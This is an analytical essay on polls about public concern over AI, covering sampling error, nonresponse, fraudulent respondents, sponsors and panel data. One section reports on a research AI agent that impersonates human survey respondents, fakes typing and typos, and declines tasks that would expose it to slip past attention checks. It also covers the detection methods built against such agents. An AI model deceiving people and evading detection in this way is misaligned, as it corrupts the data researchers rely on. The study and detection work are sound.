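Most of the shift came from the group who felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell by ten points, while the share who were more excited fell by five. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 to 33 per cent, but even if all of these additional people had become more concerned than excited, they would account for only half of the 14-point rise in that group. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey, and in the following months AI was constantly in the news, for its abilities as well as its dangers. Two polls eight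 months apart aren't enough to separate these influences.

Since then the figure has hardly moved. It was 52 per cent in both August 2023 and June 2026, although AI systems became far more capable in between and there was a good deal of safety news. This is some evidence that the news did not make the public as a whole more likely to choose this answer, or that other things offset its effect. It is weaker evidence about how worried people are, because the question offers no stronger answer.

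### Testing a two-point rise

The figure rose from 50 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent in June 2026. To decide whether such a difference could be chance, statisticians calculate its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that random sampling introduces. For two independent samples it is

SE = √(*p*₁*q*₁/*n*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *q* is 1 − *p* in each case, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, so

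SE = √(0.50 × 0.50/5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,488) = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of 2.2 points. The observed rise of two points is smaller than that, so it could easily have arisen without any change in the public.

This calculation understates the margin of error on the difference because it ignores weighting. For Pew's 2025 poll of 5,023 people, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a margin of 1.6 points, where a simple random sample of that size would have 1.38. The square of the ratio between the two margins is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance, and here it is about 1.34. For 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of 1.8 points, where a simple random sample would have 1.66, so the design effect is about 1.18.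 Multiplying each term under the square root by its design effect raises the margin on the difference from 2.2 to 2.4 points.

With that margin, the change over the year lies between a fall of 0.4 points and a rise of 4.4. Concern may still have risen, because a poll of this size can easily miss small changes. If concern had truly risen by 2.4 points, Pew would have had only an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a four-in-five chance, the true rise would need to be about 3.4 points.

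Rounding also adds some uncertainty. Pew publishes whole percentages, so the difference between a published 50% and 52% could be anything from one point to nearly three. The unrounded figures could be 50.4% and 51.6%, for example, or 49.6% and 52.4%. A strict test requires the unrounded data.

The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent, and Pew's are not, because it draws them from the same pool. When some people answer both times, part of the chance error cancels out. If the 2025 sample happened to include too many anxious people and some of them were in the 2026 sample too, both results are too high and the difference between them is less affected. Writing *m* for the number of people who answered both polls and *r* for the correlation between their two answers, the variance becomes

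SE² = *p*₁*q*₁/*n*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂/*n*₂ − 2*rm*√(*p*₁*q*₁*p*₂*q*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂).

If 1,500 people answered both polls and their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would fall from 2.2 to 2.0 points before weighting, and from 2.4 to about 2.2 after an allowance for weighting. The usual formula would therefore overstate the error somewhat, but a two-point rise would still be smaller than the weighted margin. The overlap was probably much greater between the two earlier polls, in December 2022 and August 2023, which makes the 14-point jump even harder to attribute to chance.

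The conditions of the 2025 and 2026 polls were nearly identical. Pew weighted both on the same list of characteristics, with newer population figures for most of them, and did about 3.6 per cent of the interviews by telephone each time. But in 2025 people still read the definition of AI and said how much they had heard about it before the question on excitement and concern, while Pew's published questions for 2026 start with that question. Since 95 per cent of Americans had heard at least a little about AI by 2025, few of them can have relied on the definition, but even a small effect from the change in order matters when the whole difference is two points.

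### Young adults and people in their fifties

McClain and Park emphasize adults under 30, among whom the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 47 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2026. These groups are much smaller than the full samples, so the margin of error is wider. Pew interviewed 761 people under 30 in 2025 and 569 in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The eight-point rise exceeds the margin for the difference, whether that is calculated with the basic formula (5.4 points) or from Pew's published margins of 4.2 and 4.7 points, which take weighting into account (6.3 points).

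The rise among young adults passes the significance test less easily if we account for Pew's four age groups, any of which might have produced a headline. At the 95 per cent level, one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance alone, and with four independent comparisons the probability that at least one will is about 19 per cent. A common correction makes each test four times as strict, which widens the margin for young adults to eight points, the same size as the rise.

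The longer series is more convincing than the one-year change. The share among under-30s has risen 16 points in two years, from 39 per cent in 2024, which is more than twice any plausible margin of error. Gallup found a similar shift using a different question and a different sample.

McClain and Park's figures by age also show that the flat total since 2023 results from large movements in opposite directions.

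| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

From 2023 to 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The fall has attracted much less attention. Five points of it came between 2025 and 2026, just over the 4.7-point margin of error, so that drop alone might be chance, but the share in this age group has fallen in each of the last three polls. In 2023 people in their fifties were much more likely than people in their twenties to be more concerned than excited, and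 by 2026 the reverse was true.

The people who make up an age group also change over time. About a quarter of those who were under 30 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, and teenagers who had since reached adulthood replaced them. If nobody had changed their mind, a 13-point rise would have required the share who were concerned to be about 50 points higher among the newcomers than among those they replaced. Replacement can explain a little of the rise, but most of it must come from young adults changing their answers.

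### Jobs and harm

Answers to some repeated questions have shifted much more than answers to Pew's question about excitement and concern. Expectations of job losses have risen in polls by three organisations. Gallup and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have also found that a growing share of people think AI does, or will do, more harm than good.

| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change in points |
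|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Pew: the same, ages 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| Gallup: fewer jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Gallup: the same, ages 18–29 | 62% | 75% | +13 |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 |
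| Gallup: the same, ages 18–29 | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |

Pew's seven-point rise on jobs is well outside its 2.4-point margin of error. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 per cent, so the rise came from a fall in the share who were unsure or thought AI would make little difference. However, the questions before this one had changed. Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025) shows that in 2024 people reached it after a series of questions on AI's effects, and half of them had just been asked about its effect on how people do their jobs. The published 2026 questionnaire has no such series before the question. Nobody knows which way this pushed the answers. Pew's result alone would leave some doubt, but Gallup and Quinnipiac found rises too.

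All three polls moved in the same direction at roughly the same time. Pew has only two readings, 22 months apart, so its rise could have happened at any point between them. Gallup's series dates the rise more closely. The share expecting fewer jobs was 75 per cent before 2025 and 73 per cent in 2025, so the rise to 79 per cent is recent. Quinnipiac's rise also came between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

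The polls disagree on the size of the rise, and Quinnipiac's figure is twice as large as the others. If its two samples were of similar size, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the true rise could be as small as nine points. Quinnipiac also started from a much lower level than Gallup and had more room to rise. The gap between the two pollsters narrowed from 17 points in 2025 to nine in 2026. It would be reasonable to say that the share of Americans who expect AI to cost jobs rose by six to 14 points in about a year, but not to quote 14 alone.

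Answers to other questions in Quinnipiac's polls barely changed. In 2025, 75 per cent said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and in 2026 76 per cent did. If the 2026 sample had happened to be unusually hostile to AI, distrust would probably have risen too.

Part of the rise in the share expecting more harm in Quinnipiac's polls comes from people who previously had no opinion. That share rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only four. The other seven points match a fall in "don't know" from 18 to 11 per cent. Among people who gave an opinion, the share choosing harm rose by eight points, from 54 to 62 per cent. Someone who moves from "don't know" to "more harm" has formed a view of AI, which is different from turning against it. Leaving out the undecided makes little difference on the jobs question. Among people who gave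 an opinion, the share expecting fewer opportunities rose from 60 to 74 per cent.

The trend in Gallup's question on harm depends on the starting year. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is a sharp rise from 2025 but almost no change from 2023. Pew's measure was also almost the same in 2023 and 2026, but it did not dip in between. This may be because Gallup's question calls for a judgement of AI's record so far, while Pew's is about a feeling. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, Gallup's figure was higher in 2026 than in any of the three previous years (30, 27, 36 and 47 per cent from 2023 to 2026), and Pew's also rose over the period.

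Workers' fears for their own jobs have followed a different course, changing little in the first two years. In both July 2023 and June 2025, 35 per cent of American workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI (YouGov, 2025). Quinnipiac's figure for workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24 per cent in May 2023, 21 per cent in April 2025 and 30 per cent in March 2026. Only Quinnipiac's series extends into the third year.

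YouGov found a much larger fall than other polls when it asked workers whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The share who thought so fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025, while the figure for Gallup's broader question fell by only about two points up to 2025. YouGov's 17-point fall in ten months could be a real change in how workers saw their own industry, but it would be unwise to rely on it until another pollster finds something similar.

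### Concern about extinction

Questions about jobs and general mood are only loosely related to the catastrophic risks that much AI safety news covers. The longest comparable American series on catastrophic risks is YouGov's question about how concerned people are about AI ending the human race.

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. Later results come from YouGov in November 2023 and March 2024, and from YouGov (2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey that appears to belong to the same series.

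| Fieldwork | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 adults |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 adults |
| March 2024 | 39% | 1,073 adult citizens |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 adults |
| March 2025 | 37% | (not stated) |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 adult citizens |

Concern about extinction fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, while Pew's measure of general concern stayed level after its jump. Concern about extinction then regained most of those points in the first half of 2025. YouGov correctly reported the June 2025 figure as an increase since March, but it was no higher than in November 2023 and lower than in April 2023.

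YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so margins of error are only a rough guide. YouGov puts the margin at about four points for its samples of 1,100, which means that two such polls need to differ by 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The six-point rise from March to June 2025 only just meets that standard. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall from April 2023 to late 2024, partly because the first sample was so large. The polls are not fully comparable, because those from 2023 covered all adults and some of the later ones covered only citizens. The 2023 figures also come from single questions that YouGov published by themselves, while those from March 2024 and June 2025 come from longer surveys about AI.

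YouGov found that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, at 42 and 45 per cent. By 2026, concern had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent, a gap of 17 points.

A shift this large in one group can be almost invisible in the total. Suppose liberals make up a quarter of adults and nobody else changes. A 19-point rise among liberals then raises the total by 19 × 0.25, or just under five points. With two polls of 1,100 people, a change must reach 5.7 points to be significant, so a pollster who looked only at the total would report no significant change. The rise among liberals would still be clear. Each sample would include about 275 liberals, with a margin of error of about eight points, so the margin on the difference between the two polls would be about 11 points, well below 19.

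Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life in June 2025. Republicans had been more concerned since 2021, but concern among them had fallen nine points since 2023 while concern among Democrats had risen. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall figure.

These comparisons assume that "liberals" are the same sort of people at both dates. In a repeated cross-section, respondents choose their own label in each survey, and some people change labels between surveys. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 250 call themselves liberals, and 105 of those liberals (42 per cent) are concerned about extinction. Over the next three years, 20 unconcerned liberals start to call themselves moderates, and 20 concerned moderates start to call themselves liberals. There are still 250 liberals, but 125 of them (50 per cent) are now concerned, a rise of eight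 points even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Relabelling could therefore have produced part of YouGov's 19 points, but probably not all of them. That would take about 48 such exchanges, so nearly a fifth of liberals, all of them unconcerned about AI, would have had to leave the group and be replaced by people who were all concerned. People usually change their ideological label for reasons that have little to do with AI, and then the leavers and joiners differ much less in their views on it. Relabelling would also lower concern among moderates as it raised concern among liberals.

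A pollster can remove the problem by grouping people by a label they gave earlier. YouGov does something similar with party identification when it weights its samples. In its June 2025 survey, it used the party each respondent had named around the November 2024 election. Using the same method for ideology would show whether people who identified as liberal in 2023 had themselves become more worried.

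### A British series

YouGov has a longer British series, in which it asks people to choose from a list up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5 per cent of Britons chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in the 2023 survey.

The timing matches the jump in Pew's American series, though the question is quite different. Because people can choose only three causes, AI's share depends partly on how they feel about the alternatives. But AI was the only cause that gained ground after February 2022, so its rise was not simply a by-product of declining interest in one of the others. AI remained far behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent). Americans ranked the dangers similarly that spring in a YouGov poll on nine possible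 causes of extinction. In that poll, 70 per cent thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44 per cent thought the same of AI.

In the British survey, the share of people who thought human extinction likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten, although more people now saw AI as a leading possible cause. Support for government planning changed the most. In the latest survey, 64 per cent wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44 per cent in 2022 and 27 per cent in 2016. Much of that increase came before 2022, when hardly anybody named AI as a likely cause of extinction, so support for precautions can grow without a matching growth in fear.

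YouGov ran its 2023 survey around the time of a widely reported statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov's article links the sudden increase to the statement and similar warnings, which may well have contributed. But the previous survey was 15 months earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, and the increase could have happened at any time in between. YouGov would have needed another survey in the weeks just before the statement to attribute the increase to it.

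## Who answers the polls and who pays for them

A pollster can repeat a question word for word and report a false trend, because different kinds of people may answer the second time. Most people a pollster contacts don't take part. When the University of Maryland polled Americans about AI in summer 2025, the response rate was 7.9 per cent, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With so few people answering, a small change in who is willing to answer can change the result.

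### When news changes who answers

Differential nonresponse means that some kinds of people are less willing than others to answer a poll. It can distort a single poll, and it creates a false shift in attitudes when the gap in willingness changes between two polls.

Suppose 40 per cent of the public are very concerned about AI, and 5 per cent of the people a pollster telephones agree to answer. Then an AI company admits that it lost control of one of its systems, and concerned people become slightly keener to talk. Now 6 per cent of them answer, but still only 5 per cent of everybody else. If *p* is the true share of concerned people, *a* is their response rate and *b* is the response rate of the rest, the poll will find

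*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) = (0.40 × 6)/(0.40 × 6 + 0.60 × 5) = 0.44.

Reported concern rises by four points although nobody has changed their mind. A change in who responds can also hide a real change in opinion. If true concern rises from 40 to 44 per cent, but concerned people grow tired of the subject and their response rate drops to 4.2 per cent, the poll will still show 40 per cent.

The best evidence that this happens comes from the 2012 American presidential election. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in mid-September, but trailed by about one after a poor debate on 3 October. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, argue that most of this swing was an illusion. In Pew's September poll, 47 per cent of respondents recalled voting for Obama in 2008. In its poll just after the debate, 42 per cent did, and the share who recalled voting for his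 opponent, John McCain, had risen from 32 to 37 per cent. Either the debate changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or more Republicans and fewer Democrats answered the second poll.

To find out which, the researchers used a daily poll on the Xbox games console. They analysed 83,283 users who had answered at least once before the debate and had given their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. The sample was 93 per cent male, and two thirds were under 30. To correct for this, the researchers divided the electorate into thousands of small groups, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. They estimated Obama's support within each group and weighted the estimates by each group's share of the 2008 electorate.

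When they defined the groups only by age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the published polls. When they added party, ideology and past vote, it fell by only two or three points. They also tracked people who answered in the weeks both before and after the debate, and estimated that 0.5 per cent of the electorate had switched from Obama to Romney.

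A separate RAND Corporation study supports this account. RAND questioned the same 3,666 people every week and got answers from about 80 per cent of them, so its sample could change little. Among people who backed either candidate, RAND found that Obama's support fell no lower than 51 per cent after the debate, whereas in Pew's polls it dropped from 55 to 48 per cent.

The pattern returned in 2016, when supporters of each party became more likely to answer polls after their own convention, according to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016). Gelman told Mystery Pollster that he thinks this happens generally, not only after the very biggest news events.

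The effect may be weaker for AI. Xbox users knew they were opening an election poll, but people invited to a general survey can't accept because of AI if the invitation doesn't mention it. News about AI could also make both enthusiasts and worriers more willing to answer. The poll would then include fewer people in the middle, and the balance between the two sides might not change.

Polls drawn from a respondent pool are also better protected than telephone polls against news changing who answers. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 88 per cent of invited members answered. If 40 per cent of members were very concerned and all of them answered, while 88 per cent of the rest did, the poll would report only 43 per cent as very concerned. Many people refused to join the pool, so its members may differ from the public, but they joined before the news, so it can't have influenced that choice.

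### What weighting can correct

Weighting corrects for differential nonresponse only if, within each group, the people who answer have the same views as those who don't. After the 2012 debate, weighting by age and education failed because Republican graduates were answering more readily than Democratic graduates. Many AI polls now also weight on party or past vote, which would have corrected most of that error. For example, the University of Maryland poll weighted on party, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the 2024 presidential vote among its weights.

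Party predicts attitudes to AI much less well than it predicts votes. On YouGov's extinction question in 2026, concern was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. If the share of liberals in a sample were five points too high and the share of conservatives five points too low, the poll would overstate concern by 0.05 × 17, or less than one point. Weighting on politics can remove that error, but it can't correct the result if, in both parties, worried people have become more willing to answer than relaxed people.

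To correct for this directly, a pollster would need to know how many people in the country are worried about AI, and no census or election provides that number. The share who have heard a lot about AI is no substitute, because a big news story actually raises that share. Weighting a new sample to match last year's share would remove part of the change the pollster wants to measure.

Pollsters with a respondent pool could copy the Xbox method by asking all members about AI when they join and weighting every later sample to the same mix of those answers. If 40 per cent of the pool were very concerned on joining, but 44 per cent of those who answer after an incident come from that group, the pollster would weight the group back down to 40 per cent. This would stop changes in people's willingness to answer from looking like changes in opinion, though it wouldn't show whether the pool resembles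 the public. Re-interviewing a fixed group, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does, serves the same purpose if few people drop out.

### Volunteers and bogus respondents

People in opt-in samples choose to take online surveys, often for small payments, so they probably spend more time online than the average adult and are more used to AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a study which found that 34 per cent of respondents from the survey platform Prolific had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 13 per cent of Americans described themselves as regular chatbot users in the same year. The two measures differ, but the gap is consistent with opt-in respondents being more used to AI. Familiarity could make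 them more relaxed about AI or more worried about their jobs, so it isn't obvious whether opt-in polls overstate or understate concern. If the error stays the same over time, it would distort the level of concern without creating a trend.

Some people who volunteer for polls don't read the questions. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts. When Pew put the question to a probability sample, the figure was about 3 per cent, according to UnHerd. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though WPXI puts the true share at roughly zero.

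Pew uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who want to finish a survey quickly and collect the reward, and who often say "yes" to everything. Pew surveyed 11,114 volunteers for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) and included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. Eighteen per cent failed at least one of the four questions.

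Seven per cent of the volunteers, and 10 per cent of those who gave their age as under 30, answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 ordinary yes/no questions. In a similar test in 2023, the figure for probability samples was between 1 and 2 per cent. Across 13 other questions, moving an answer from last to first on the screen raised its share among the volunteers by an average of seven percentage points, and by 11 points among under-30s. Removing everyone who had failed a trap question reduced the increase to three points overall and four among under-30s.

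Bogus answers can skew a poll because they don't cancel out. Mercer found that the least reliable respondents favoured Donald Trump by about 30 points just after he won the 2024 election, while similar respondents in an earlier study had favoured Joe Biden, the winner in 2020. In AI polls, such respondents would probably overstate their concern if "very concerned" were always listed first, and overstate their trust if asked "Do you trust AI?"

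If *f* is the share of fabricated answers, *T* the percentage of genuine respondents who choose an answer and *B* the percentage of fabricated responses that do, the poll will report

*R* = (1 − *f*)*T* + *fB*,

which differs from the truth by *f*(*B* − *T*). The table shows the error when 90 per cent of the fabricated responses choose the answer in question.

| Genuine share (*T*) | 2% fabricated | 5% fabricated | 10% fabricated | 18% fabricated |
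|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.7 points | +4.3 | +8.5 | +15.3 |
| 20% | +1.4 | +3.5 | +7.0 | +12.6 |
| 50% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.0 | +7.2 |

Fabricated responses distort the results for rare answers most, so a poll finding that a small minority hold an extreme view about AI deserves more suspicion than one finding that half the public are concerned. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* acknowledges that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results on the opinions of adults as a whole.

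A false trend appears when *f*, the share of fabricated answers, changes between polls. If half the public are concerned in both polls and *f* rises from 2 to 10 per cent, reported concern will rise by about three points.

Something like this happened to YouGov on another subject. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published YouGov polls in which monthly church attendance in England and Wales rose from 8 per cent in 2018 to 12 per cent in 2024. Among men aged 18 to 24 it apparently rose from 4 to 16 per cent, according to Relevant's *Recent Study Touting Spiritual Growth in England Found to be Fraudulent*. YouGov later found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 sample and admitted that it had not run some of its checks properly, and the charity withdrew the report (Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). By the formula, if all the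 fraudulent respondents claimed to go to church, they could have produced the whole national rise by making up only about 4 per cent of the sample.

YouGov's American data on AI and extinction also come from volunteers, but bogus answers would have to be much more common to explain the changes in concern. Concern rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025. For fabricated answers to produce that rise, they would have to make up nearly 10 per cent of the June sample and all express concern, and the March sample would have to contain none. To explain the 19-point rise among liberals since 2023, a third of the liberal respondents would have to be fake. The increase in concern among young adults is even more reliable, because Pew and Gallup both found it in probability samples.

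### AI systems that take surveys

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that can take online surveys by itself. The program gives a language model an invented identity, including an age, income and home state, and records its answers to keep later ones consistent. It types one key at a time and makes spelling mistakes that match its invented level of education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Some checks use tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the American constitution, and the program declined 97.7 per cent of these.

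Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents per poll would have been enough to reverse the lead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, whose samples averaged about 1,600. The number is small because the race was close. Adding 52 fake respondents who were all worried about AI to a poll of 1,600 people, half of them worried, would raise the worried share from 50 to 51.6 per cent, and a five-point rise would take nearly 180.

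Five survey researchers replied that passing a test once is much easier than staying undetected on a survey platform. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies such as Prolific track each member's identity, devices and behaviour over time, and that Westwood did not release the program's code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

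Prolific also funded a study of how often AI systems answer surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study found likely AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detector.

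A university team, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), then ran a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection methods on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five methods that flagged many agents and very few people. One detects unnatural typing, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine will read. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms.

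| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People observed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

These figures are higher than Prolific's, partly because a person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail the tests. The samples are so small that Prolific's 6 per cent is not clearly different from the rate for people observed in person. The tests never caught an agent designed with full knowledge of them, so the true rates could in principle be higher. But that agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, a loss that will discourage people less if such agents become cheaper.

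Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Ratings averaged 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Removing the suspect responses from Mechanical Turk cut its average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the 0.85 from people observed in person. The suspect responses directly distorted a measured attitude to AI, but this case is extreme because people who let AI take their surveys can be expected to approve of the practice.

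Probability samples are much less exposed to fraud, because nobody can sign up for them. Pew says its members take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a cheat on its panel would make less than about $22 a month. Five automated accounts each taking 200 one-dollar opt-in surveys a day could in theory make $30,000 a month. This difference in incentives is real, though Pew has a stake in the argument too, since it uses only probability samples.

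### Who pays

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular policy. The AI Policy Institute wants public oversight of AI to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence" (*New Polling*, 2026), and its sister organisation lobbies for this. By contrast, Dupont and colleagues' 2024 poll for the consultancy Public First has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants America to lead in AI adoption and complains that the media "regularly vilified" the technology.

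A sponsor can influence what the public hears without falsifying anything, because it chooses the subject, the date and which result goes in the headline. It can commission a poll in the week after an alarming incident, when concern may be briefly higher, or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. It can also use slanted wording.

Comparisons with independent polls suggest that sponsors' results are often broadly right. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that in June 2026 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards for advanced AI to every alternative offered. In a Fox News (2026) poll a month earlier, between 77 and 83 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said the government had done too little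 to regulate AI. The three organisations asked different questions, so the comparison can confirm the direction of opinion but can't show whether the AI Policy Institute's figures were a few points too high.

Public First asked a question similar to one of Quinnipiac's. In 2024, 51 per cent of its respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, the same share as Quinnipiac found in March 2026. But when Public First asked how people felt about AI, the most common answer was curiosity, while in YouGov's poll in spring 2026, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". The polls are two years apart, so opinion may have changed in between, and the sponsor may have had nothing to do with the difference. A journalist who compared the two results could still report that a curious public had become fearful.

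Sponsors can reply that they publish their questions and results in full and hire reputable pollsters. The AI Policy Institute does publish complete results, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also tests whether voters' preferences hold when the wording changes, which few independent polls do. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, likewise gives results by party. Readers can check these documents for leading questions, but can't learn from them about polls that a sponsor never released. Both groups say only that they interviewed people through "web panels", whereas the University of Maryland named its three main suppliers.

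Hiring a well-known pollster also doesn't guarantee reliable results. The Bible Society says that it repeatedly asked YouGov whether the rise in churchgoing was reliable, and that YouGov assured them it was.

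## Interviewing the same people again

Only a panel study can show who changed their answer and in which direction, because researchers interview the same people each time and match their answers.

### What matching adds

In both August 2023 and June 2026, Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Suppose a pollster had put Pew's question to the same 1,000 people on both occasions, with these invented results:

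| | Concerned in 2026 | Not concerned in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned in 2023 | 400 | 120 | 520 |
| Not concerned in 2023 | 120 | 360 | 480 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Net change is zero, but 240 people have switched, so gross change is 24 per cent. Two separate polls would show only the totals, which would be the same if nobody had switched, or if 960 people had, with all 480 unconcerned people changing places with 480 concerned ones.

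The pollster could also look at who the 240 are. Pew's separate samples suggest that concern rose among young adults while it fell among people in their fifties. Matched answers would show whether people also moved in both directions within each age group, and whether the newly concerned had something else in common, such as having lost a job or started using chatbots.

### Switching by mistake

Some of the 240 may not have changed their minds. People misread questions, click on the wrong answer or hesitate between two answers and pick one. Suppose each answer has a probability of 0.1 of being the opposite of the person's real view. Someone whose view stays the same will then appear to switch if exactly one of their two answers is wrong, which has a probability of

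2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Out of 1,000 people, 180 would appear to switch even though nobody had changed their mind. Mistakes in one direction largely cancel out mistakes in the other, so they distort an estimate of net change much less than a count of people who switched.

If a share *g* of people really did change their minds, the share who appear to switch is

0.18 × (1 − *g*) + 0.82 × *g*,

because a real change shows up when both answers are right or both are wrong. For this to equal the 24 per cent in the table, *g* must be about 9 per cent. Only some 94 people would have changed their minds, and about two thirds of the apparent switchers would be people who had not. The result depends heavily on the error rate. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, 18 per cent of people really changed, and if 14 per cent are wrong, practically nobody did. Two interviews can't show which of these is right.

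Questions about money give an idea of how much people's answers vary in practice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses data from the American Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The correlation between their two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 that it was no help in predicting it. The financial crisis came between the interviews and gave some people a good reason to change their answer. The correlation in the invented table above is 0.52, so a gross change of 24 per cent would not be unusual.

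### A third interview

A third interview helps to separate mistakes from changes of mind, because only changes of mind accumulate. Suppose 240 people also switch between the second interview and a third. The number whose first and third answers differ then depends on why people switched.

| Reason for switching | First and second answers differ | First and third answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only | 240 | 240 |
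| Mistakes in 10% of answers, plus some real changes | 240 | 289 |
| Real changes only | 240 | 365 |

If all the switches are mistakes, answers in the third interview will differ from those in the first no more than answers in the second did. If all the switches are real, more people will have changed their view by the third interview, but fewer than 480, because some will have changed back.

Researchers usually make this calculation with correlations. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, then

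reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃.

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences in their views. In the middle row of the table, it is 0.52 × 0.52 / 0.42, or about 0.64. A reliability of 1 would mean that people made no mistakes.

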